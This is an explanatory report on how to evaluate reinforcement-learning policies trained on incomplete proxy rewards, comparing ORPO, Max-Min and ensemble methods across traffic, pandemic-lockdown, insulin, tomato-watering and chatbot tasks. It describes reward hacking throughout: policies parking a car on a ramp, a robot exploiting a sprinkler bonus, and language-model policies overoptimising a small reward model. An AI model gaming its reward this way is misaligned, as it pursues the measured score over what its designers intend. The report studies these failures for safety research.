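# Testing whether a policy trained on an incomplete reward does well under the true one

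## The evaluation problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions. Each decision earns a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the software to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the designer can specify the reward exactly because the rules define a win. Most practical goals are harder to specify, so designers use a *proxy reward*, an imperfect substitute built from the parts of the goal that they could measure or thought to include. Software that does very well on the proxy may still do badly on the *true reward*, the objective the designer cares about. Such software is also hard to evaluate, because the only score readily available is the proxy score, which training has already raised.

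PandemicSimulator models how COVID-19 spreads through a population while a program uses test results to set the level of lockdown. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained such programs on a proxy reward with three terms: infections, a preference for lower lockdown stages, and a preference for smooth changes between stages. The reward they treated as the true one also includes political cost, with the same weight as infections. A program that keeps infections very low and the lockdown schedule steady gets an excellent proxy score, but we learn very little from that score about its political cost, which could be high or low. The evaluation problem is to find a number that would show that the program is acceptable.

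### Policies, occupancy and return

A *policy* is the decision rule that training produces. It takes the current *state* (here, the test results and the present lockdown stage) and picks an *action* (the next stage), sometimes partly at random. A state together with the action taken in it is a *state-action pair*, and a reward function gives every pair a number.

The *return* of a policy is the reward it collects on average over time, with later rewards counting for less. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $R$ for the reward and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Then

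$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Most of the experiments below use $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front turns the discounted sum into a discounted average.

*Occupancy* is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The shares add up to one, and they give a second way to write the return:

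$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the occupancy of the pair. Return is simply the average reward under the policy's occupancy. This identity matters a good deal for evaluation. Nothing about the reward enters the occupancy, so an evaluator who has recorded where a policy spends its time can score it afterwards under any reward at all, including one that nobody had thought of during training.

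Many rewards are weighted sums of *features*, measurable quantities such as commute time or the number of infections. In the lockdown case the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 10\,f_{\text{infection}} + 0.1\,f_{\text{stage}} + 0.01\,f_{\text{smooth}},\qquad R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{proxy}} + 10\,f_{\text{political}},$$

with each feature signed so that higher is better. Political cost is an *unseen feature*: the true reward uses it and the training reward lacks it. (The weights alone don't settle how much each feature matters, because the features come in different units.)

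Finally, the evaluation needs a *reference policy*, a known policy to compare the new one against. The *density ratio* of a pair is the new policy's occupancy of that pair divided by the reference policy's. A ratio of 1 means that both policies spend equal time there, and a ratio of 50 means that the new policy spends 50 times as much time on a pair the reference policy rarely visits. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. It is zero when the two occupancies match and grows quickly as the new policy concentrates on pairs that are rare under the reference policy.

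A made-up miniature of the lockdown problem, with only three state-action pairs, shows how these quantities fit together.

| State-action pair | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy's occupancy | Trained policy's occupancy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few infections, light restrictions | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Many infections, light restrictions | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
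| Almost no infections, severe restrictions | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

Compared with the reference policy, the trained policy raises the proxy return from 5.0 to 9.8 but lowers the true return from 4.2 to 2.6. The chi-squared divergence is 7.12, and nearly all of it comes from the third row.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

A reward can produce bad results without being a proxy for the true reward. For example, training a policy on the true reward multiplied by minus one would make the true return collapse, but that reward was never a good measure of the true one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a definition that excludes such cases and also specifies how bad a result must be to count as a failure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, had earlier called a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected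 return can never lower the expected true return. This definition is too strict for practical use because, as Laidlaw and colleagues read the 2022 result, only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualifies.

Their own definition starts from how people come up with proxies. A traffic engineer who picks average speed as a stand-in for good traffic flow has ordinary driving in mind, and in ordinary driving higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. So they ask for agreement only on the behaviour of a particular policy, which they call the base policy and Liu and colleagues call the reference policy. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, each pair counting in proportion to its occupancy:

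$$r=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\;\frac{R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{proxy}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\;\frac{R_{\text{true}}(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The definition also covers rewards learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$ if the learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most $\epsilon$ times the true reward's variance. An error of a fifth of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

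*Reward hacking* then has a plain meaning. It occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy ends up with a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}}).$$

This threshold is used because a designer whose new policy does worse than the reference policy would have done better to keep the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, a policy trained on average speed learns to park a car permanently on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway no longer have to let anyone merge, so average speed rises, but the commutes of everyone stuck behind the parked car grow without limit. Human drivers rarely do this, so the behaviour did not disturb the correlation between average speed and the true reward under the reference policy. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues checked, the proxy correlated with the true reward under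 the reference policy, but unrestrained training on the proxy pushed true return below the reference level.

The miniature above also fits the definition of reward hacking, with a correlation of about 0.82 between the proxy and the true reward. Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee that the trained policy does well. If the reference policy had never used severe restrictions, only the first two rows would count. The proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on those rows, so $r$ would be exactly 1, but the trained policy's true return would be just as poor. A feature that hardly varies under the reference policy has little effect on the correlation, however much it matters once a new policy changes it. Pairs that the reference policy never visits, called *uncovered pairs*, have no effect on the correlation.

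Evaluations often use the *normalised return* to compare scores on a common scale. It is the policy's return minus the reference policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. A value of zero means the policy does as well as the reference, and a policy with a negative normalised true return is reward hacking. In the miniature, the trained policy scores +1.16 on the proxy and −0.42 on the true reward.

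A policy can beat a poor reference policy and still perform badly, so the absence of reward hacking does not by itself make a policy acceptable. The comparison's usefulness depends on where the reference policy came from.

### Five test environments

Liu and colleagues ran their comparisons in the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues, with the same reference policies. In all five, the experimenters know the true reward but keep it out of training, which makes the environments useful as tests. Several of the reference policies come from behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy recorded decisions.

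| Environment | Proxy reward (weights) | True reward (weights) | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: autonomous cars merge with human drivers on a highway | Velocity (1), acceleration (1), headway (0.1) | Commute time (1), acceleration (1), headway (0.1) | Clone of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving |
| Pandemic: a program sets lockdown levels | Infections (10), lower stage (0.1), smooth changes (0.01) | Infections (10), political cost (10), lower stage (0.1), smooth changes (0.01) | Clone of a mix of real government strategies and hand-made ones |
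| Glucose: a program doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Expected patient cost (single feature) | Health risk from blood glucose (single feature) | Clone of a conventional insulin controller with clinically tuned settings |
| Tomato: a robot waters plants on a small grid | Tomatoes watered, plus a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler | Tomatoes watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions mixed in |
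| Language model: a chatbot answers prompts | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 1.4 billion parameters after ordinary supervised fine-tuning |

Headway is the gap between vehicles. The language-model task is a small case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's preferences between answers. The state is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends there, so the task fits the same definitions with a discount factor of zero. It has no named features, and its "true" reward is also a stand-in, supplied by a bigger and more reliable model.

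Some reference policies are harder to beat than others. A policy that beats the Pandemic reference improves on something close to what governments did. In Tomato, Laidlaw and colleagues added the random actions to leave room for improvement.

### Which errors leave a feature unseen

Three of the environments (Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose) come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which sorts faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrates them with traffic. *Misweighting* means the proxy counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, for instance with too little weight on acceleration. An *ontological* error means the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the intended concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. A *scope* error means the proxy measures the right quantity over too small a domain. For example,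 a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets without noticing.

Misweighting involves no unseen feature, since everything in the true reward is already in the proxy. Ontological errors typically do involve one, and the first three environments in the table are all of this kind. Traffic lacks commute time, Pandemic lacks political cost and Glucose lacks health risk. Pandemic fits the label a little loosely, because its proxy doesn't put anything in the place of political cost. It just leaves it out. (Glucose has also changed sides over the years. In Pan and colleagues' version, health risk was the proxy and the missing item was cost.)

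Scope errors are less clear-cut. The city's proxy has an unseen feature only if speed on local streets counts as a separate feature, rather than as part of a single speed feature measured in too few places. Liu and colleagues classify both Tomato and the language-model task as scope errors, but neither has an unseen feature in the strict sense. Tomato's proxy contains everything in the true reward plus a misleading bonus.

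They also describe the five environments as covering all three kinds of error. Going by the rewards in the table, though, no proxy differs from its true reward in the weights alone, unless an omitted feature counts as a feature with weight zero. That reading has some merit, because once political cost is on the list of candidate features, an evaluator can vary its weight like any other and see how the policy's return changes. Testing for a feature that nobody has listed is harder.

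### The policies under comparison

Most of the comparisons involve four training methods. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), from Laidlaw and colleagues, maximises proxy return minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so raising the proxy return improves the objective only while the policy stays near the reference policy. The penalty's theoretical strength is $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is large for a weak proxy and zero for a perfect one. Outside the language-model task, ORPO has to estimate the density ratio. It uses a *discriminator*, a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. ORPO\* is the same method with a much more thoroughly trained discriminator. Liu and colleagues added it to see how much of any difference comes from better estimation alone.

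Their own method, Max-Min, trains the policy to maximise its lowest return over a set of rewards. The set contains every reward that, under the reference policy, has correlation $r$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and variance. They derive a formula for this lowest return. Linear Max-Min restricts the set to weighted sums of named features, with no negative weights.

All four methods optimise without access to the true reward. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the ORPO set-up does use the true reward to choose $r$, by picking the value with the best true return. Nobody could do this if the true reward were hidden. Liu and colleagues instead choose $r$ for their own methods by worst-case return.

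That difference in tuning reflects a disagreement about which number should decide whether a lockdown policy is fit for use. One option is to reveal the hidden reward after training and report the policy's return on it, including political cost. Another is to report the policy's lowest return under any reward in a stated set, which does not require knowing the true reward but does require someone to choose the set. A third is to score the policy on many plausible rewards and report a summary, such as the average, a low quantile, or the regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best available one.

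## The view that the score should be the return on one hidden true reward

In a simulator, the designer can write down the true reward, train the policy only on an incomplete one, and then compute the policy's return on both. The case for relying on the true return is that it measures what the designer cares about.

The true return is also easy to estimate. An evaluator runs the policy many times and averages the total true reward per run, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. This doesn't require the density ratio, which is hard to estimate where the new policy goes often and the reference policy rarely does. An evaluator can also find that a proxy's crudeness did no harm in a particular case, because the policy trained on it does well on the true reward.

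### From gridworlds to larger simulators

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, is an early example of the practice. It presents a set of small tasks on a grid, each with a reward that the software receives and a performance function that stays hidden from it. In the tomato-watering task, which comes from this set, a robot standing at the sprinkler earns a bonus because every tomato looks watered from there, but the hidden function counts only the tomatoes that really have water.

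In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt applied the same test to four larger simulators: the traffic, lockdown and insulin tasks, plus River Raid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these simulators, trained policies on each, and scored the policies on the true reward. To test whether more capable software exploits a faulty proxy more, they mostly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. As checks, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

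The true return dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five the drop was abrupt once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic task, smaller networks slowed the other cars a little so that one could merge, while larger networks parked the merging car on the ramp. In the lockdown task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before many patients had reached intensive care. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, which is what the proxy rewards. But restrictions are politically damaging when the public sees no sign of an outbreak.

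Because these drops are abrupt, the true return can collapse at the next network size even when the smaller networks did well, so an evaluator has to measure it afresh for every new policy. The proxy return may not show the drop. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its accelerations more precisely, the proxy return stayed roughly constant while the true return fell.

The other four proxies did not cause this damage. For example, one River Raid proxy rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored points at checkpoints, so the true return rose along with the proxy return.

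The count of five is slightly uncertain, though. Pan and colleagues list a River Raid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement among the harmless ones, but they also report that longer training on what appears to be the same proxy eventually lowered the true return. Since the researchers designed all nine proxies, the count can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail in general.

### Measuring against a reference policy

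A falling true return isn't enough to tell whether the policy at the end of the decline is acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues used the reference policy's true return as a fixed pass mark. They trained policies with several kinds and strengths of penalty for moving away from the reference policy, using five random seeds for each combination. For comparison, they trained one set of policies on the proxy with no penalty and another directly on the true reward. The table gives median true returns for the four environments other than the language model.

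| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| ORPO, best penalty strength | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |
| ORPO's share of the possible gain | 84% | 11% | 86% | 124% |

Laidlaw and colleagues do not report the last row, which is calculated from these medians. It divides ORPO's gain over the reference policy by the gain from training on the true reward.

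The first row shows how badly unrestrained training failed. In Traffic, it fell short of the reference by a factor of about 25. The results are little evidence of how often such training fails, because Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately chose training settings under which it would. They wanted to test whether a penalty could prevent the failure, and it did in all four environments.

The bottom row shows that a policy can pass with only a small part of the possible gain. In Pandemic, ORPO passes with 11% of the gain achieved by training on the true reward. The best variant of the penalty reached −10.24, which is only 21% of that gain. In Tomato, ORPO did better than the policy trained on the true reward, so that policy is a strong comparison rather than the upper limit on performance that Laidlaw and colleagues included it as.

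Scoring policies by the hidden reward also revealed a difference between penalties that seem similar. A simpler penalty than ORPO's compares only the actions that the two policies choose in each state. In Glucose, its chi-squared version reached −74,800 at its best strength, slightly worse than the reference policy. This penalty can fail because a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step takes similar actions but can still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. ORPO's penalty also compares the states that the policies reach, so it takes the change in glucose into account.

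### Putting the returns on one scale

Raw returns are hard to compare across environments because their scales differ and their units are arbitrary. Returns in Traffic reach about −1,000, while those in Tomato are below 10. Liu and colleagues therefore report normalised returns. In Traffic, Max-Min has a raw true return of −750.32, and the reference policy has one of −1,004.33. The gain is 254.01, which is divided by a spread of 20 to give a normalised score of 12.70.

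The procedure is useful because it removes the units without changing the ranking. Suppose someone multiplies the reward by a positive number $a$ (by measuring commutes in minutes instead of seconds, say) and adds a constant $b$. Every policy's return changes from $J$ to $aJ+b$. The constant disappears in the subtraction. The factor $a$ multiplies both the gain and the standard deviation $\sigma$, so it disappears in the division:

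$$\frac{J(\pi,aR+b)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},aR+b)}{a\,\sigma}=\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma}.$$

A policy with a higher raw return therefore also has a higher normalised return. Liu and colleagues give the following scores, with the true return first and the proxy return second.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.91 / 3.41 | −1.04 / 1.75 | 6,000 / 100.48 | 6.28 / 6.83 |
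| ORPO\* | 10.26 / 1.35 | 1.18 / 1.18 | 6,300 / 116.36 | 4.00 / 3.98 |
| Max-Min | 12.70 / 3.63 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 6,300 / 102.66 | 4.56 / 4.68 |
| Linear Max-Min | 16.46 / 2.40 | 3.65 / 7.60 | – | – |

Thirteen of the fourteen policies have a higher true return than the reference. ORPO has the highest true return in Traffic and Tomato, even though Max-Min was meant to improve on it. Max-Min's advantage is in worst-case return. Proxy return predicts the ranking poorly in Traffic, where Max-Min has the highest proxy return but two other policies have clearly higher true returns.

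ORPO in Pandemic is the exception. Its proxy score is +1.75 and its true score is −1.04, so it is reward hacking by definition. In this environment the true reward is the proxy plus a political term, so the raw true return minus the raw proxy return gives the political term's contribution. That contribution averages zero for the reference policy, whose returns are both −12.01. ORPO's proxy return is −10.61 and its true return is −12.84, so it gained 1.40 over the reference policy on infections, lockdown stage and smoothness but lost 2.23 to the political term.

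The same subtraction explains the other rows. ORPO\* and Max-Min have identical true and proxy scores because their political cost is zero. Linear Max-Min has a higher political cost than ORPO, but it gains so much on the other terms that it still ranks first.

ORPO sometimes does better than the reference in Pandemic. Laidlaw and colleagues found that it did, as the earlier table shows. When Liu and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths for it, two gave a true return above the reference's −12.01, the better of them −11.45. Most of the other seven fell short by less than 0.3. ORPO's true return in Pandemic seems to be close to the reference's, with small changes in training deciding whether it is above or below.

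### What the divisors imply

A normalised score of 12.70 should mean a gain of 12.70 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues report both raw and normalised returns, so dividing the raw gain by the normalised gain gives the standard deviation they must have used. Readers can then compare it with the proxy standard deviation listed for ORPO's penalty.

| Environment | Divisor for the proxy return | Divisor for the true return | Listed standard deviation of the proxy |
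|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 20 | 20 | 0.0002 |
| Pandemic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Glucose | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The second and fourth columns should describe the same quantity, but they differ by a factor of 100,000 in Traffic, 10 in Pandemic and Glucose, and 8 in Tomato. Part of the explanation could be that the raw returns are totals over a whole run and the listed values apply to single steps. In that case the factor should equal the number of steps in a run. Ten steps would be ten days of a pandemic or, with a dosing decision every five minutes, fifty minutes of insulin treatment, and both seem far too short. It is also odd that the two Traffic divisors agree, given that one reward uses velocity and the other uses commute time. (In Pandemic the match makes sense, since the two rewards differ only by a political cost that the reference policy seems not to incur.)

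One printed normalised score, Linear Max-Min's 3.65 in Pandemic, doesn't match its raw true return of −9.90. That return is 2.11 above the reference, and dividing this gain by the score's divisor should give 2.64. A raw return of −9.09 would give exactly 3.65, so someone may have swapped two digits. Linear Max-Min comes first in Pandemic with either score.

The units matter more when a reader wants to set a policy's true score beside its worst-case score, which makes sense only if both use the same unit. There is a way to check. Write $L$ for the density ratio and $\tilde R$ for a reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The policy's return on $\tilde R$ is the average of $(L-1)\tilde R$ under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product can't exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. Here those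 sizes are the square root of the chi-squared divergence and 1, so

$$\big|J(\pi,\tilde R)\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L-1)\,\tilde R\big]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In the three-row miniature, the limit is $\sqrt{7.12}\approx 2.67$, and the scores of +1.16 and −0.42 are well within it. The limit holds as long as the policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits, and Liu and colleagues detected no uncovered pairs in Glucose.

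For Max-Min in Glucose, the paper reports a proxy score of 102.66 and a worst-case score of −1.71 at a correlation level of 0.9. Under its formula for worst-case return, these scores imply a chi-squared divergence of about 57,000, so no normalised return should exceed about 239. The reported true score is 6,300, so the true, proxy and worst-case columns can't all be in the same unit. A likely cause is the heading of the true column, which says that its entries are in thousands. That is right for the raw returns but may have been left in the normalised table by mistake. Without it, the true score is 6.3, which is well within the limit, and the normalising divisor becomes 5,000.

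None of this affects the signs or the rankings, because dividing a whole column by a positive number changes neither. The finding that ORPO hacks the Pandemic proxy therefore still holds. But the table can't support a claim that policies improved more in Glucose than in Traffic, or that a true score of 12.70 outweighs a worst-case score of −268.

### A weak reference flatters every policy

Since each score starts from a subtraction, a worse reference policy raises the scores of all the policies under comparison. Tomato is the clearest case, because Laidlaw and colleagues weakened its reference on purpose. The policy they trained on the true reward scored 8.54. If that were the pass mark, ORPO's raw return of 9.10 in Liu and colleagues' experiments would still pass, but Max-Min at 8.24 and ORPO\* at 7.96 would fail, although nothing about them has changed. (The comparison across papers is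 rough. The reference policy itself scores 5.86 in one and 5.96 in the other.)

Even the Pandemic reference, which imitates real governments, scores far below what is achievable. The policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65, while the best of Liu and colleagues' policies scored below −9. An evaluator who has the true reward may as well train one policy on it to see how far a passing policy falls short.

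### One reward out of many

Someone had to write the hidden reward, which this report has so far taken as given. In Pandemic, the verdicts depend on its weight of 10 for political cost. The raw returns are enough to recalculate the scores for other weights. With a weight of 6, ORPO would have narrowly beaten the reference policy and wouldn't count as reward hacking. With a weight of 20, Linear Max-Min would have dropped from first place to below the reference, whichever version of its misprinted score is right. Max-Min and ORPO\* would score the same at any weight because they incur no political cost. That is an advantage if nobody is sure how much political cost matters, but a single true return doesn't show it.

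The same problem is clearer in the glucose task, where health risk and cost swapped roles as the training reward and the true reward between studies. Both are reasonable to care about in a treatment. A policy could pass either study's test and fail the other's, and calling health risk or cost the true reward doesn't settle which matters more.

Another complaint is that ORPO's tuning relied on the true reward. The full results from Laidlaw and colleagues show how much this helped. The table gives ORPO's median true return at each penalty strength, as a fraction of the proxy's listed standard deviation.

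| Penalty strength | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

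Someone without access to the true reward could easily have picked a bad penalty strength. In Pandemic, the result collapses to −27.16 one step away from the best setting. The strongest penalty isn't necessarily safe either. In Glucose, it produced a policy well below the reference, and Liu and colleagues found the same at that setting, with ORPO at −90,200 against a reference of −79,700.

A strength of 0.2 beats the reference in all four environments, though only narrowly in Pandemic, which limits the complaint. A designer who used that value for every task would have avoided reward hacking in all four, but could not have known to choose it without first seeing true returns like these.

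That catch is also the best reply to both objections. A true return in a simulator can test the methods and measures that people will have to rely on when no true reward is available, though it can't certify a deployed lockdown program, because the real public's objections may not match the political term in the code. If an evaluator claims that a good worst-case score means a policy is safe, the only way to check is to compare how policies with good and bad worst-case scores do on a known reward. Liu and colleagues make that comparison possible by reporting a true return beside every worst-case return. Even the theoretical guarantees need a true reward, since they assume a value for $r$, which is a correlation with the true reward. The objection about single draws is a good reason to hide several different rewards instead of one.

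## The same view applied to language models

The designer of the lockdown task could write political cost into the code, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a chatbot's answer good. To measure a true return, an evaluator therefore has to choose a grader that was not used in training and treat its scores as the true reward. The grader is useful only if its scores reflect something that the training reward misses.

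A chatbot's training reward usually comes from a reward model, and a small one may detect little beyond tone, format and topic. A much larger reward model can also detect whether the reasoning is coherent, and human raters can check claims against other sources. For programming tasks, the training reward is often the share of tests a program passes, and hidden tests can cover requirements that the visible ones leave out, such as speed on large inputs. If the reward comes from a checklist of grading criteria, the evaluator can withhold some of them from training, for example whether a medical answer asks about the patient's other drugs.

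### Gold reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the design that later studies build on. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. It labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimise a policy on one of the proxies and record how its gold score changes as the policy moves away from the starting model. Because the gold model supplied the labels, its score is the true reward by construction, and it can grade any number of answers at little expense. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

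Gao and colleagues optimised policies in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. They measured distance by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. With $d$ as its square root and the starting model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores:

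$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta$ governs how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both coefficients change smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so the gold score is predictable for proxies of other sizes.

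The formulas also separate two kinds of failure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the stretch in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises, so it begins at the peak of the curve. Reward hacking, as defined so far, begins only when the curve falls back to zero. That happens when $d$ is twice its value at the peak for best-of-n sampling, and about 2.7 times that value for reinforcement learning. Between the peak and zero, a policy still passes the comparison with the reference policy, even though more training makes it worse.

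Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty during training raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given distance, but produced no measurable improvement in the gold score at that distance. Someone with only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty helped. Larger policies scored better overall and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores still peaked at a similar distance to those of smaller policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

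The fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

### A small proxy and a larger judge

Laidlaw and colleagues also paired a small proxy with a large true reward, but they obtained the two models differently. The 70-million-parameter proxy was trained on AlpacaFarm, a published collection of preferences between answers. The 8-billion-parameter true reward was an existing model from the research institute AI2, and it wasn't used to label the proxy's training data. A policy can therefore score low on the true reward because the proxy learned its data badly, or because the two models learned different standards for a good answer.

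They compared the chi-squared penalty behind ORPO with the KL penalty that chatbot developers normally use. The two differ most on answers that were rare before training. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, the chi-squared penalty is 98 and the KL penalty is 3.6, before each is multiplied by the chosen penalty strength. The table gives median true scores over five random seeds. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16.

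| Penalty strength | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

The chi-squared column, read from the bottom up, has the same shape as the gold-score curves. As the penalty weakens, the policy moves further from the reference model, and its true score rises slowly and then collapses. The best setting scored 0.57 above the reference model, while training without a penalty scored 7.21 below it. The policy beat the reference model at five of the nine strengths with the chi-squared penalty and at two with the KL penalty.

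The KL penalty's success here is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that it didn't work, because they compared policies at the same distance from the starting model. A penalty can give no benefit at a given distance and still prevent a collapse by stopping the policy from moving so far.

Very strong penalties should leave a policy roughly unchanged, but the scores in the bottom row are 0.12 to 0.24 below the reference. Differences of that size in this score probably aren't meaningful.

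Liu and colleagues repeated the task with ORPO, Max-Min and an ensemble of five proxies. The ensemble's normalised figures in the table are its raw gains divided by about 0.065 for the true reward and 0.095 for the proxy, which are divisors inferred from the other two methods' scores.

| Policy | True, raw | Proxy, raw | True, normalised | Proxy, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 15.97 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 |
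| ORPO | 16.51 | −0.23 | 8.30 | 0.63 |
| Max-Min | 16.32 | −0.21 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble | 16.12 | −0.17 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

All three methods beat the reference model on the true reward, so none of them is reward hacking. But the proxy ranks them in the opposite order to the true reward. Overoptimisation would produce this reversal if all three policies were already past the peak in true reward, but three policies from three different methods aren't enough to establish that.

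The pass mark is also uncertain. The same reference model scored 16.37 in one study and 15.97 in the other, although Liu and colleagues say they used the same prompts and the same 8-billion-parameter grader. That difference of 0.40 is larger than the gains of Max-Min (0.35) and the ensemble (0.15). Only ORPO would have passed if the mark had been 16.37. Scores from this task are therefore worth comparing only within one study.

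The normalised true scores have a units problem similar to the one in Glucose. The chi-squared divergences implied by Liu and colleagues' worst-case scores limit normalised returns to about 2.4 for ORPO and 1.0 for Max-Min, well below 8.30 and 5.38. Either the divisor of 0.065 is too small to be the spread of individual answers' scores, or the divergence estimates are too low. The signs and the ranking still hold, but 8.30 cannot safely be read as a gain of 8.30 standard deviations.

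Another limitation is that we can't tell from this task what the proxy missed. In Pandemic, subtracting the proxy return from the true return isolates political cost. Here the same subtraction gives the difference between two neural networks' scores, which has no label like "political cost" and may mix many features.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is meant to improve the proxy itself. Liu and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained 70-million-parameter network, on the same preferences but with different random seeds, and averaged their scores to get the reward. The hope is that a policy can't easily get high scores from all five unless its answer is good.

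How far this works depends on how much the models' errors have in common. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{5}\Big).$$

Averaging five models removes 80% of the variance if their errors are unrelated, but only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Five models that share pretraining and data have probably learned many of the same mistakes, which would explain why the ensemble's true score rose so little. Adding more such models would not help detect a feature that none of the five can detect.

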